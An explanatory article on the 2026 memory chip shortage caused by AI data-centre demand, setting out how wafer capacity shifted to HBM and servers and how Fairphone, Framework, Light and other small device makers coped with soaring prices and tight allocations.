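# Fairphone and other small device makers in the 2026 memory shortage

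## Why AI data centres left less memory for phones and laptops

In 2026 small makers of phones and laptops faced memory prices several times those of a year earlier, and sometimes could not get chips at all, because the chips had gone to AI data centres. The technology press nicknamed the shortage "RAMageddon". The Dutch maker of repairable phones Fairphone, the American maker of modular laptops Framework and the Finnish phone maker Jolla responded with higher prices and smaller memory configurations. Jolla also responded with a phone that had two motherboard layouts.

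### Kinds of memory

A phone or laptop has two kinds of memory. DRAM is the working memory, listed as "RAM" on specification sheets, and it holds data only while the device is on. NAND flash is the storage, which keeps photos, apps and the operating system when the power is off. A phone advertised as "8GB/256GB" has 8 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of NAND flash.

DRAM comes in several forms. Most current laptops and desktops use DDR5, usually on modules that the owner can replace. Ordinary servers also use DDR5, on a type of module called an RDIMM. Older PCs, televisions and network equipment still use DDR4, the previous generation. Phones use LPDDR, a low-power DRAM that manufacturers usually solder to the circuit board, and so do many thin laptops, as the trade site EMSNow noted in December 2025. LPCAMM2, a newer type of module, holds LPDDR and is removable. HBM, or high-bandwidth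 memory, which phones and ordinary laptops don't use, is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data very quickly.

Two generations of LPDDR were on sale when the shortage began. The market-research firm TrendForce reported in *DDR4 and LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025) that the older one, LPDDR4X, was used mainly in mainstream and entry-level phones. The newer LPDDR5X went into mid-range and high-end phones, notebooks and AI servers. Makers of mid-range and high-end phones were therefore competing with data centres for the same type of chip.

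Laptops and servers use NAND flash in solid-state drives (SSDs). Phones use it in smaller components built to one of two standards, eMMC for cheaper models and UFS for faster ones. Some phones instead use a multichip package, a single component that contains both DRAM and NAND flash.

### How device makers buy it

Memory made up 15–20% of the bill of materials for a mid-range phone, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), which the research firm IDC published that December, before the steepest price rises. The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts for one device, before assembly, software, transport, tax and profit.

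Regular buyers negotiate a contract price with the memory makers, typically for a quarter at a time. A firm without a contract, or one that needs more than its contract provides, pays the spot price, which is the open-market price for immediate purchase. The two prices can differ widely. In February 2026 a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module cost $820–950 on contract and $2,200–2,500 spot, according to figures from the data firm CFM in GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). Spot sellers also become harder to buy from when they expect prices to rise. By mid-October 2025 they were holding back stock and module makers had stopped quoting, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). A component trader in Shenzhen told Reuters, for an investigation published that December, that distributors' quotes had lasted a month before the shortage but now expired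 daily and sometimes hourly.

A buyer also needs an allocation, the quantity of chips that a supplier agrees to sell it in a given period. In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron, the American memory maker, that they would take as much as it could deliver at any price, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to South Korea to lobby for supply. IDC wrote that Apple and Samsung could use their cash and long-term agreements to secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead, while small and local PC makers would suffer most.

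Suppliers consider a customer's past purchases when they allocate future supply, which puts a firm that buys little at a disadvantage. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) reports that in August 2026 phone brands had comfortable stocks and weak sales but still tried to take the full volumes in their contracts to get priority the next year. By October some were buying only the minimum amount of flash storage needed to maintain a supplier relationship, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

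### How HBM and servers took the wafers

Memory makers build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a factory can process only a limited number each month. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three companies that dominate DRAM, divide their wafers between DDR, LPDDR and HBM, so using more wafers for one leaves fewer for the others. HBM took about 2% of the wafers until recently and was heading for 20% by the end of 2026, according to *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026), a blog post summarising an essay by David Oks. A gigabyte of HBM also uses more than three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of DDR or LPDDR.

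If an industry makes 100 wafers and HBM's share rises from 2% to 20%, the number left for the rest of the market falls from 98 to 80, a drop of about 18%.

If total capacity also grows by 10% over the same period, the industry makes 110 wafers. HBM takes 22, which leaves 88 for the rest of the market, about 10% fewer than its original 98. Total capacity would have to grow by 22.5%, to 122.5 wafers, for the rest of the market's 80% share to stay at 98.

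The shift to HBM also reduces the total amount of memory produced. If an ordinary wafer yields one unit of memory and an HBM wafer yields a third of a unit, the original 100 wafers produced 98 units of ordinary memory and about 0.7 of HBM, or 98.7 in total. After the shift, 100 wafers produce 80 units of ordinary memory and 6.7 of HBM, or 86.7 in total. Total output falls by 12%, even though the factories process the same number of wafers.

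These sums isolate one mechanism and do not measure phone memory in 2026. The 2% figure is undated, so the shift may have taken several years, and manufacturers fit more gigabytes on a wafer as their processes improve. IDC still expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026, though that was slow by historical standards. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* gives the threefold figure some independent support, putting the cost of making HBM at roughly three times that of conventional DRAM.

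Phones and laptops had to share the 80 wafers with servers, which also need ordinary DRAM. Suppose, with invented numbers, that servers used 30 of the original 98 wafers and 36 of the remaining 80. Everyone else would go from 68 wafers to 44, a loss of 35%. The shift toward servers is well documented. In September 2025, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025), the three big suppliers were giving most of their advanced production to server DRAM and HBM, crowding out PCs and phones. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026) reported that by January 2026 American cloud companies were reserving capacity in advance and other buyers had to accept higher prices.

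Training a large AI model relies on HBM. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling on other software, also rely heavily on general-purpose servers full of RDIMMs. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (3 July 2026) identified those servers as the main memory platform for agents. It also reported that suppliers were still delivering the volumes agreed with PC makers for 2026 but were moving capacity to servers, which left less memory for PCs beyond those agreements.

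The big cloud companies are spending far more on memory than any phone maker could. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that their capital spending would rise 98% that year and that DRAM and NAND flash would take up 47% of it.

NAND flash became scarce for a different reason. Cloud companies had relied on hard disks for bulk storage, and when disks ran short in 2025 they quickly turned to large flash drives. As a result, the flash maker SanDisk raised prices by 10% and Micron stopped quoting prices for a time, according to I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25*, which relays a TrendForce survey. The DRAM shortage then began to reduce flash production. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) reports that by February 2026 manufacturers were converting some flash lines to DRAM, which they expected to be more profitable,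 even though they had more flash orders than they could fill.

### Why the memory makers chose servers

The most obvious reason is profit, which TrendForce's *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) cited. HBM3e, the generation of HBM in use in 2025, had sold for four to five times the price of server DDR5, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. If a gigabyte of it takes three times the wafer area, a wafer of HBM3e brought in about 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5, which is a good premium but much smaller than the price gap suggests.

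HBM's higher margins did not last. TrendForce expected the ratio of HBM to DDR5 prices to shrink to between one and two by the end of 2026, and at that ratio a wafer of DDR5 earns more than a wafer of HBM. In late October 2025, TrendForce (2025) already expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3e the next year, and TechInsights found the two selling at nearly the same price in the second quarter of 2026. Some suppliers moved capacity back to DDR5. Higher margins therefore explain the early rush into HBM better than they explain its growing share in 2026. Earlier commitments probably explain much of that growth. According to Reuters, by October 2025 SK Hynix had sold all its chips for 2026 and Samsung had found customers for its 2026 HBM.

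None of this helped phone makers much. The wafers that left HBM went to DDR5, and servers were the best customers for that too.

The memory makers had also just been through a slump. At the end of 2024, DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock, according to TrendForce figures in the Reuters investigation. TrendForce's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (2024) forecast that prices of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would fall 8–13% in the first quarter of 2025. Manufacturers had already become more cautious in the second half of 2024 and cut output of DDR3 and DDR4, according to TrendForce's *Downstream Inventory Reduction Eases DRAM Price Decline in 2Q25* (2025). TrendForce's *3Q25 NAND Flash Contract Prices Projected to Rise 5–10%* (2025) noted that flash makers cut production in the first half of 2025. DRAM stocks then fell to three to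 eight weeks by July 2025 and two to four weeks by October.

Memory stocks can run down in months, but new capacity takes at least two years to build. A memory executive told Reuters that manufacturers feared new plants would stand idle if the AI boom ended. Willison attributes the same caution to earlier failures of many memory companies, which left only three large ones. There is stronger evidence that manufacturers cut output than that they cut investment. Samsung and SK Hynix had announced new capacity by late 2025, though they didn't say how much of it would make conventional memory. New factories for conventional chips would not open until 2027 or 2028.

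The older memory used in cheap phones became scarce for a separate reason. Competition from Chinese chipmakers, chiefly ChangXin Memory Technologies, gave the big suppliers a reason to stop making it. Micron said in June 2025 that it would stop shipping DDR4 and LPDDR4 within six to nine months. Phone makers could not simply switch to newer memory because the processors that worked with LPDDR4X had not yet been upgraded, according to TrendForce's *Transition between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025). Their panic buying caused LPDDR4X's largest quarterly price rise in nearly a decade, while the newer LPDDR5X was still fairly easy to buy. Samsung later reversed part of its plan to leave the older memory business and extended production of DDR4.

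### Contract prices from early 2025 to the end of 2026

In early 2025 there was little sign of the price rises that followed. In the second quarter TrendForce expected PC DRAM prices to stay level, and its flash survey, reposted by TechPowerUp, gave stable prices for phone storage and a rise only for NAND wafers. Prices turned in the autumn, and conventional DRAM rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter, according to the TrendForce data in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) gives the overall forecasts for the second quarter of 2026, and its blog post *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026) gives the mobile figures. For the last quarter of 2026, 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, relayed TrendForce's view that phone memory prices would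 keep rising, though more slowly than before, while phone makers' allocations stayed tight.

The table shows TrendForce's figures as changes from the previous quarter. All are forecasts except the DRAM figure for the fourth quarter of 2025. A dash means that only the figure for conventional DRAM as a whole applies to that quarter.

| Quarter | All conventional DRAM | PC DRAM | Mobile LPDDR | NAND flash | Source |
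|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Q25 | down 8–13% | down 8–13% | LPDDR4X down 8–13%; LPDDR5X down 3–8% | down over 10% | TrendForce |
| 2Q25 | down 0–5% | flat | LPDDR4X down 0–5%; LPDDR5X up 0–5% | phone storage flat; wafers up 10–15% | TrendForce; TechPowerUp |
| 3Q25 | up 10–15% | up 8–13% | LPDDR4X up 38–43%; LPDDR5X up 10–15% | up 5–10% | TrendForce, July; TrendForce, August (LPDDR); TrendForce (NAND) |
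| 4Q25 | up 45–50% | – | – | up 5–10% (first forecast) | Evertiq; I-Connect007 |
| 1Q26 | up 90–95% | up over 100% | both types up about 90% | up 55–60% | TrendForce |
| 2Q26 | up 58–63% | – | LPDDR4X up 70–75%; LPDDR5X up 78–83% | up 70–75% | TrendForce; *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* |
| 3Q26 | up 13–18% | – | up 8–13% | up 10–15% | TrendForce; TrendForce (LPDDR) |
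| 4Q26 | up 10–15% | – | up, by less than in 3Q26 | up 15–20% | Evertiq; 蘇 (LPDDR) |

Five quarterly increases, starting in the fourth quarter of 2025, compounded to raise the price of conventional DRAM to 5.4 to 6.5 times its level in the third quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, LPDDR5X cost almost four times as much as at the end of 2025, so memory that had cost a phone maker $10 now cost about $38. NAND flash ended 2026 at 3.3 to 3.9 times its price a year earlier.

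TrendForce's forecasts were too low when buyers most needed them. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it first predicted that conventional DRAM prices would rise 8–13%, then raised that to 18–23% at the end of October, but the actual rise was more than double the second forecast. It raised its forecast for the next quarter from 55–60% in early January to 90–95% four weeks later. The price change in the second quarter of 2025 was probably also above the figures in the table, since buyers began stockpiling against American tariffs in April and TrendForce's *U.S. Tariffs Spurs Surge in Stockpiling* (2025) raised its expectations without giving new numbers.

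Individual buyers' price rises also differed from these averages. In July 2026 the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese company that buys chips to build memory modules, said that suppliers had announced third-quarter rises of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND flash, according to TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026). Both are well above the survey's forecasts of 13–18% and 10–15%. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reported that month that several American cloud companies, by contrast, had signed multi-year agreements that limited how far suppliers could raise their prices. Small device makers without such agreements did not have this protection. By December such limits covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

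A recovery in supply had little to do with the slower price rises of late 2026. TrendForce's release of 3 July attributed the 13–18% forecast to already high prices and to PC and phone customers who were close to the limit of what they could afford. Some phone makers cut production, which eased the market for phone storage, but suppliers kept moving DRAM capacity to AI. On 8 December, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) relayed a press report of another increase, with HBM and server memory rising the most.

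## November 2025 to March 2026: buying memory without knowing the price

TrendForce's contract prices apply to firms that already have a willing supplier, and in the winter of 2025–26 a small maker could not count on having one. Raymond van Eck, Fairphone's chief executive, later told Reuters that a firm without an allocation was out of the game, according to WinFuture's *Speicherkrise* (2026), a German summary of the Reuters report. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* reports that availability was replacing price as the main concern across the whole market.

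### Why a higher offer did not secure supply

In a memory shortage, suppliers ration a fixed quarterly output among their customers, and a small firm can't outbid larger customers as easily as it could in an ordinary market because its higher offer brings the supplier very little extra money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier sells a cloud company 1 million gigabytes at $10 each, and a phone maker offers $13 each for 20,000 gigabytes. Diverting the chips would earn the supplier another $60,000 but leave it short on a $10 million order from a customer likely to order again next quarter.

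The real differences in scale are larger than that. *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (Patel, 2026), a post that Framework's chief executive Nirav Patel began in December 2025 and has updated roughly monthly, puts the memory in one rack of Nvidia's GB300 AI servers at 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X. That is enough for a thousand laptops, and an AI data centre holds thousands of racks. Light, an American maker of deliberately simple phones, had shipped 20,000 of its Light Phone III since the model's launch in spring 2025, according to IntoMobile, and RAM shortages had slowed production. Even at 8 gigabytes each, those phones would need only as much working memory as nine or ten racks.

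The largest buyers had also stopped bargaining over price. In October 2025, the American cloud companies offered Micron open-ended orders, which left smaller customers with no set price to outbid. Other suppliers also had more requests than they could meet. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent company, told a forum in Seoul that he worried about how to handle requests from so many companies, according to Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. He added that companies SK Hynix failed to supply might not be able to do business at all. Even Winbond, a Taiwanese chipmaker with about 1% of the DRAM market, had a customer asking for a six-year agreement.

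Payment terms made matters worse for small firms. Suppliers began to require prepayment or faster payment, according to the Wikipedia article *2024–present global memory supply shortage*. A device maker must then finance each memory chip for months, until it has built and sold the device. When the price of the chip triples, the firm needs three times as much cash to buy it, and small firms usually find it harder to borrow than large ones.

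Tuddenham (2026), in *AI Demand Eats Memory Chip Supply*, argued that the most exposed companies might be those with the weakest supplier relationships, not the smallest ones. Framework is a reasonable example of a small firm with good relationships. It buys from Micron, from distributors, and from module makers such as ADATA that use chips from all three big manufacturers. Large device makers were also under pressure. IDC reported that Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and ASUS were warning customers of price rises of 15–20% and new contract terms, and The Verge's *The RAM shortage is coming for everything you care about* described pressure even on Apple, which usually gets the prices it wants from suppliers. But large firms were better able to cope. ASUS, for instance, held about four months of inventory in November 2025.

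For firms without that weight, the usual advice was to plan early and accept more kinds of chip. Avnet, a chip distributor, noted that large customers could commit to big volumes while others had to rely on planning. Graham Scott, interviewed in Jabil's *Why AI Is Reshaping Memory Supply*, recommended that companies have their engineers approve alternative parts, such as chips with a different speed grade or voltage. Patel gave similar advice in January 2026, in Lon.TV's *The RAM Crisis Explained*. He said a firm that did not know where its memory would come from in two months had "better go and qualify every possible source". Qualifying a part means testing it in the product before relying on it. Some large American manufacturers were by then testing memory from China's ChangXin, which many had avoided because of sanctions and doubts about long-term supply.

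Buyers also placed the same order with several suppliers because they did not know which one would deliver. A firm that needs 10,000 modules but orders 10,000 from each of three suppliers adds 30,000 to total orders. If many firms do this, orders far exceed real demand, and buyers later cancel some of them. Patel told Lon.TV that nobody knew the true supply and demand because of duplicate orders, cancelled allocations and hoarding, and that the duplicates could make the shortage look worse than it was.

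### Orders with the price left open

In March 2026, The Verge asked phone makers at Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade show in Barcelona, how they were buying memory. Kaiwei Tang, Light's chief executive and co-founder, gave the most detailed answer in the resulting article, *Phone makers of all sizes are feeling the RAM crunch* (Johnson, 2026). Foxconn, which builds Light's phones and supplies its parts, had explained the new terms to him a couple of months earlier. Light could order memory, Tang said, but "they don't tell you how much it costs until the day they ship", which he compared to trading stock. Light could still refuse the chips when it heard the price, but the seller would then offer them to the next company in a long queue.

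Framework accepted stricter terms. By September 2026 it was ordering components far ahead without knowing the price, the delivery date or the final quantity, as Reuters reported on 16 September and WinFuture summarised. 快科技's *没有配额就出局！内存荒持续至2027年* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Framework could not cancel these orders and placed them because it could not afford a large stockpile. In March 2026, though, it was still selling certain large SSDs from earlier purchases at well below market prices. Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* also identifies early ordering as a common response among small makers.

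Light has the right to refuse a ruinous price, but if it refuses, it gets no memory and can't make phones. Framework gave up that right. The accounts don't include what it got in return, but the benefit was likely higher priority for supply, since a supplier that has seen customers duplicate and cancel orders has good reason to prefer one that can't back out.

Suppose a laptop maker accepts orders for 5,000 laptops with 32 gigabytes of memory each and sets its prices assuming memory will cost $10 per gigabyte. It then commits to buying 160,000 gigabytes. If the supplier charges $16 per gigabyte on delivery, the memory costs $960,000 more than planned, and the firm has already promised its customers a price. If only half the memory arrives, 2,500 customers must wait or accept laptops with less memory. If the whole delivery is two months late, the firm has paid for screens, batteries and processors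 that it cannot yet sell as laptops.

Like the orders that the cloud companies offered Micron, Framework's orders didn't fix a price. But the cloud companies were offering to buy everything, and they could absorb a high price far more easily. For a small manufacturer, one expensive delivery can make a product no longer worth making. Avnet gives the example of a simple device whose processor, flash and RAM cost $5 each, with another $5 for all the remaining parts. If the price of the RAM rises to $20, the total cost of the parts rises 75%, from $20 to $35.

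The larger phone makers at the Barcelona show had other options. Angus Ng, Xiaomi's director of communications, told Johnson that the company could aim for bigger volumes of mid-range and entry-level phones to lower its costs. It would not cut the specifications of its flagships, and it had kept the European prices of the Xiaomi 17 and 17 Ultra level with the previous year's models. Xiaomi had also told Reuters in late 2025 that its other businesses would help cushion higher memory costs. Light had shipped only 20,000 phones and had no comparable volume. Stefan Streit, chief marketing officer for Europe at the Chinese electronics maker TCL, said that nobody was excluded from the problem. Higher prices did affect everyone, but Tang's account suggests that the risk of getting no chips at all was much less evenly spread.

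### Framework's prices, month by month

Framework published more about its memory prices than most device makers, so its customers could follow the shortage almost month by month. The company sells laptops ready-built or as a "DIY Edition", for which buyers choose and install the memory and storage themselves. Most of its laptops use removable DDR5 modules. The Framework Desktop, a small desktop computer, uses soldered LPDDR5X.

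Framework's first step, announced on 25 November 2025, was to stop selling memory modules on their own. It had not yet raised prices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Framework stops selling standalone RAM to ward off scalpers*, it wanted to keep resellers from buying up the modules and to save them for people ordering a DIY laptop. Only two of the 21 memory listings in its shop remained available, both for the older DDR4.

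In Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district, Reuters found 32 gigabytes of DDR5 selling for more than 47,000 yen, up from about 17,000 yen in mid-October. Even after Framework raised its DDR5 prices by 50% in December, they were still below the open market, so it added a rule that anyone returning a DIY laptop also had to return the memory bought with it. Otherwise a reseller could have ordered a laptop with cheap memory, returned the laptop and sold the modules.

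The table lists the main changes. The July figure comes from 3DTested's *Framework raises RAM prices for the third time in three months* (2026), and the January figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Framework's latest update brings more bad news about memory and storage pricing*. The other figures come from Patel's post.

| Date | DDR5 modules | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $3.75–5 per GB | – |
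| December 2025, first rise | up 50% | no change |
| 17 December 2025 | – | SSDs up |
| 24 December 2025 | $10 per GB; slightly more for 48GB modules | – |
| 12 January 2026 | – | Framework Desktop up by at least $40 |
| 11 February 2026 | $12–16 per GB | Framework Desktop and its mainboards up 6–16% |
| 9 March 2026 | $13–18 per GB | Framework Desktop up again, by less; some SSDs and ready-built Laptop 16 models up |

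By March the price per gigabyte had risen to about three and a half times its July level. The smallest modules went up the most. An 8-gigabyte module bought with a laptop rose from $40 in September 2025 to $130 in February 2026, while a 96-gigabyte kit rose from $480 to $1,340, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes*. Both cost $5 per gigabyte in September, but by February the small module cost about $16 per gigabyte and the large kit about $14.

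Framework's prices rose somewhat faster than contract prices. WinFuture reports TrendForce's later figure for the first quarter of 2026 as a rise of 93–98%. After a 45–50% rise the previous quarter, that put conventional DRAM at 2.8 to 3 times its price in the third quarter of 2025. The comparison is rough, since Framework's prices are for finished modules and TrendForce's figures cover many kinds of chips. Still, a firm that buys partly through distributors probably pays closer to the spot price, which was far above the contract price that winter.

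The percentage increases for the Framework Desktop look small because they apply to the price of the whole computer. If memory makes up a quarter of a computer's price and the cost of memory rises by 40%, passing on that increase makes the computer 10% more expensive. The 128-gigabyte version's price rose the most because it uses eight of the largest LPDDR5X chips, which had gone up in price more than the smaller ones by January. Framework kept the 32- and 64-gigabyte versions closer to their original prices.

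### How averaging the stock sets the price

From 24 December Framework set its module prices by weighted average cost, the average price paid per unit in stock, with each purchase weighted by its quantity. For example, if a firm has 600 gigabytes bought at $4 each and 400 bought at $16, it has paid $8,800 for 1,000 gigabytes and charges $8.80 per gigabyte. Once it has sold all of this and restocked at $16, it must charge $16, so its customers see an 82% rise even though the market price has not changed.

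In practice a firm restocks before it runs out, which spreads the rise over several steps. If it sells half of the 1,000 gigabytes and replaces them at $16 each, the average cost per gigabyte rises to $12.40. Repeating this raises the average to $14.20, and then to $15.10. These are increases of 41%, 15% and 6%, although the market price stays at $16 throughout.

This makes Framework's price list an unreliable guide to what suppliers were charging in any given month. Its DDR5 prices rose by 20% or a little more in February and by 8–13% in March. The smaller March increase could reflect either a calming market or a shrinking share of old stock. Patel blamed the March increase on both higher supplier prices and the end of the cheaper stock, and wrote that Framework could not yet tell whether costs had stabilized.

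Averaging favours people who buy early in a shortage. In the example, a 32-gigabyte module costs $282 before the old stock runs out and $512 afterwards. Customers with pre-orders did even better because Framework kept the price from the day of the order, even when it raised prices before shipping. Later buyers pay the full market price, but no more than they would at a shop that had charged $16 a gigabyte from the start. The early buyers' saving comes from the firm, which could have sold its $4-a-gigabyte memory for $16.

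That choice costs the firm cash at a bad time. Selling 1,000 gigabytes at $8.80 a gigabyte brings in $8,800, which buys 550 gigabytes of new stock at $16. To replace everything it sold, the firm has to find another $7,200, perhaps in advance if its supplier wants prepayment. A shop that charges the replacement price from the first day does not have this gap.

When prices fall, this method leaves a firm's average cost above the market price. A firm holding 1,000 gigabytes bought at $16 that adds 1,000 at $8 has an average cost of $12, 50% above the market price. Its customers would then do better to buy elsewhere. Framework promised to lower its prices when its costs came down, but under this method the reductions would lag behind the market, just as the increases did.

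Customers have to trust Framework's claim that it only passed on its costs, because the blog lists selling prices and not what the company paid. Comparisons with other sellers give the claim some support. In December, Framework's modules were cheaper than most of those in shops, and far below the $25 per gigabyte that Apple was charging. By February, some were slightly cheaper than the market and others were more expensive, and the company told customers to buy those elsewhere.

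### Letting customers bring their own modules

Framework could give that advice because a DIY laptop does not have to come with memory. Customers can reuse compatible modules from an old computer or buy them from any shop. In December Framework said it would link to PCPartPicker, a price-comparison site, from the page where customers choose their memory. It also pointed them to a list of modules it had tested.

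Unlike a phone maker, Framework can still sell a laptop when it has no memory. Suppose it sells 1,000 laptops that each need 32 gigabytes, and 400 of the buyers bring their own. Framework then has to find 19,200 gigabytes instead of 32,000, and at $16 per gigabyte it ties up about $205,000 less in stock. Those 400 customers have to find the memory themselves and take on the price risk. Patel described this to Lon.TV as sharing some of the burden. Customers who reuse an old module bear hardly any of it, and their laptops don't add to the demand for new memory chips.

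Framework also gives up little income by letting customers buy memory elsewhere, because it sells memory at close to cost. A manufacturer that makes much of its profit on memory upgrades would lose far more. But when prices fall, customers could leave Framework with expensive modules from orders it had no right to cancel.

Removable memory protected only part of Framework's business. Ready-built laptops come with memory installed, and buyers of the Framework Desktop cannot supply their own because the chips are soldered to the board. Pre-orders also carried risk because Framework had promised a price for memory it might not yet have bought. It kept those promises through March, but in July a supplier more than doubled its price for LPCAMM2 modules, and Framework cut the amount of memory in some customers' orders.

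## April to July 2026: smaller configurations and cancelled products

Until March 2026, Framework's customers paid more for memory but mostly got what they ordered. Between April and July, the company paused one product, changed the drives in others and halved the memory in some existing orders. Other small makers dropped whole models. In June, The Next Web's *AI's memory crunch just killed a phone. Even Apple flinched* (2026) described a shift from higher prices to changes in the products themselves, although the first small makers had cut products months earlier.

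### New drives and a paused storage card at Framework

Framework's DDR5 prices barely changed that spring, apart from a rise for 8-gigabyte modules in May. The company had bought many SSDs in 2025 and sold them well below the market price, but by mid-June it had used up most of that stock, and replacements cost several times as much. It then raised its prices to $135 for a 500-gigabyte SanDisk drive, $265 for 1 terabyte and $505 for 2 terabytes, according to PC Gamer's *Modular laptop maker Framework forced to push SSD prices even higher*.

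Framework's ready-built laptops had mainly used drives from Western Digital, whose flash business is now SanDisk. On 12 May Patel wrote that the company was qualifying a mix of SanDisk, ADATA and Phison drives for those laptops, and by June it was also looking for other suppliers for the DIY Edition.

Qualifying a drive takes work because an SSD combines flash chips with a controller, the chip that manages where data goes. PC Gamer's *Framework says DDR5 memory costs remain fairly stable* noted that drives of the same capacity can use different controllers and flash. They can therefore behave differently in the same laptop, so Framework tests each new one for performance, efficiency and stability. This typically means checking that the drive does not overheat during a long copy, drain the battery when idle or fail to wake from sleep. Qualifying another drive gives a company another seller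 to buy from, but the testing costs about the same whether it buys 500 drives or 500,000, so the burden is heavier for a small company.

This led to cheaper storage on 25 June for the Laptop 13 Pro, a new model that had not yet shipped. The laptop offered an optional drive using PCIe Gen 5, the fastest connection then common in PCs. Such drives run hot and use a lot of power, so even many expensive laptops don't include them. Framework tested and approved one from ADATA that was faster and more efficient than its first choice and cost much less. The 1-terabyte version, at $299, was cheaper than the earlier 500-gigabyte drive, according to PC Gamer's *We finally have some good news for you*. Framework moved everyone who had ordered 500 gigabytes to the larger drive and lowered their price.

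A smaller drive can cost more than a larger one if few companies make it. An SSD reaches its top speed by reading many flash chips in parallel, and a 500-gigabyte drive has too few to use a Gen 5 controller's full speed. Manufacturers therefore make few Gen 5 drives of that size, and Tom's Hardware's *Framework's Laptop 13 Pro DIY Edition now costs less than before* gives this as the likely reason for the old drive's price. Framework had secured only one fair-sized batch of the ADATA drives, so the saving is weak evidence of lower prices in the wider market.

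Framework found no such substitute for its 250-gigabyte Storage Expansion Card, a small module that slides into the side of its laptops and works like a USB drive. The card contains little besides flash and a controller, so its cost closely follows the price of flash. Framework raised the card's price in April, and on 15 June it announced that it had paused production because new cards would have cost many times the original price. It kept selling the remaining stock and hoped to resume production if it found another source of flash.

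### The Laptop 13 Pro: enough modules, wrong sizes

Framework unveiled the Laptop 13 Pro in April, with the DIY Edition starting at $1,199. The Intel version uses LPCAMM2 modules, while the AMD version uses ordinary DDR5. Customers paid a deposit and joined numbered batches, which Framework would ship in order. Faults in the touchpad and display delayed the first laptops from June to July, and Framework let customers adjust their memory orders in the meantime, according to Engadget's *Framework delays Laptop 13 Pro shipments by a month*.

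Patel wrote on 22 July that Framework had forecast a low to middle double-digit percentage rise in memory prices from the second quarter to the third. The memory supplier then quoted more than double what Framework had paid for its existing stock.

Framework's forecast was reasonable, since TrendForce predicted that LPDDR prices would rise only 8–13% that quarter. Compounded with the 78–83% rise TrendForce had forecast for LPDDR5X the quarter before, though, that makes an increase of 92–107% over the two quarters. If Framework bought its existing modules at first-quarter prices, the new quote may simply have reflected the market's rise since then. Patel did not say when Framework bought them.

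Framework already had one memory module for every pre-order, but too few of the larger sizes. It did not explain the mismatch. The changes customers made in June may have contributed, but any firm that buys memory before its orders are final has to guess which sizes it will need.

Framework gave the 64-gigabyte modules to the earliest batches and moved later customers down one size. The table combines the allocation in Patel's post with the module prices in Tom's Hardware's *Framework nearly doubles memory pricing for 32GB, 64GB Laptop 13 Pro overnight*. Mainboards are the main circuit boards that owners of older Framework laptops buy as upgrades.

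| Memory ordered | Laptops to Batch 4, mainboards to Batch 7 | Later batches |
|---|---|---|
| 64GB | 64GB at $849 | 32GB at $439 |
| 32GB, DIY laptop or mainboard | 32GB at $439 | 16GB at $239 |
| 32GB, ready-built laptop | no change | no change |
| 16GB | no change | no change |

The ready-built laptops escaped because Framework did not yet sell a version with the same Core Ultra X7 processor and 16 gigabytes.

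An invented example shows how the allocation worked. Suppose 100 customers order one module each, 40 of them 64 gigabytes, 40 of them 32 and 20 of them 16, and the firm has 20, 40 and 40 of those sizes in stock. Twenty of the 64-gigabyte customers get what they ordered and the other 20 get 32 gigabytes. That leaves 20 modules for the 40 customers who ordered 32 gigabytes, so 20 of them get 16 gigabytes instead. Every customer gets a module with at least half the capacity they ordered.

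Framework could instead have protected everyone who ordered 32 gigabytes. Then 20 customers who had ordered 64 gigabytes would have received 16, a quarter of their order. The method it chose affected more people, including some who had ordered a size that was not in short supply, but it limited how much each of them lost.

New customers paid $800 for 32 gigabytes, up 82%, and $1,600 for 64, up 88%. Both prices work out to $25 per gigabyte, the same as Apple charged in December. The 16-gigabyte module stayed at $239 until the old stock ran out.

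### Raising prices, delaying orders or cutting memory

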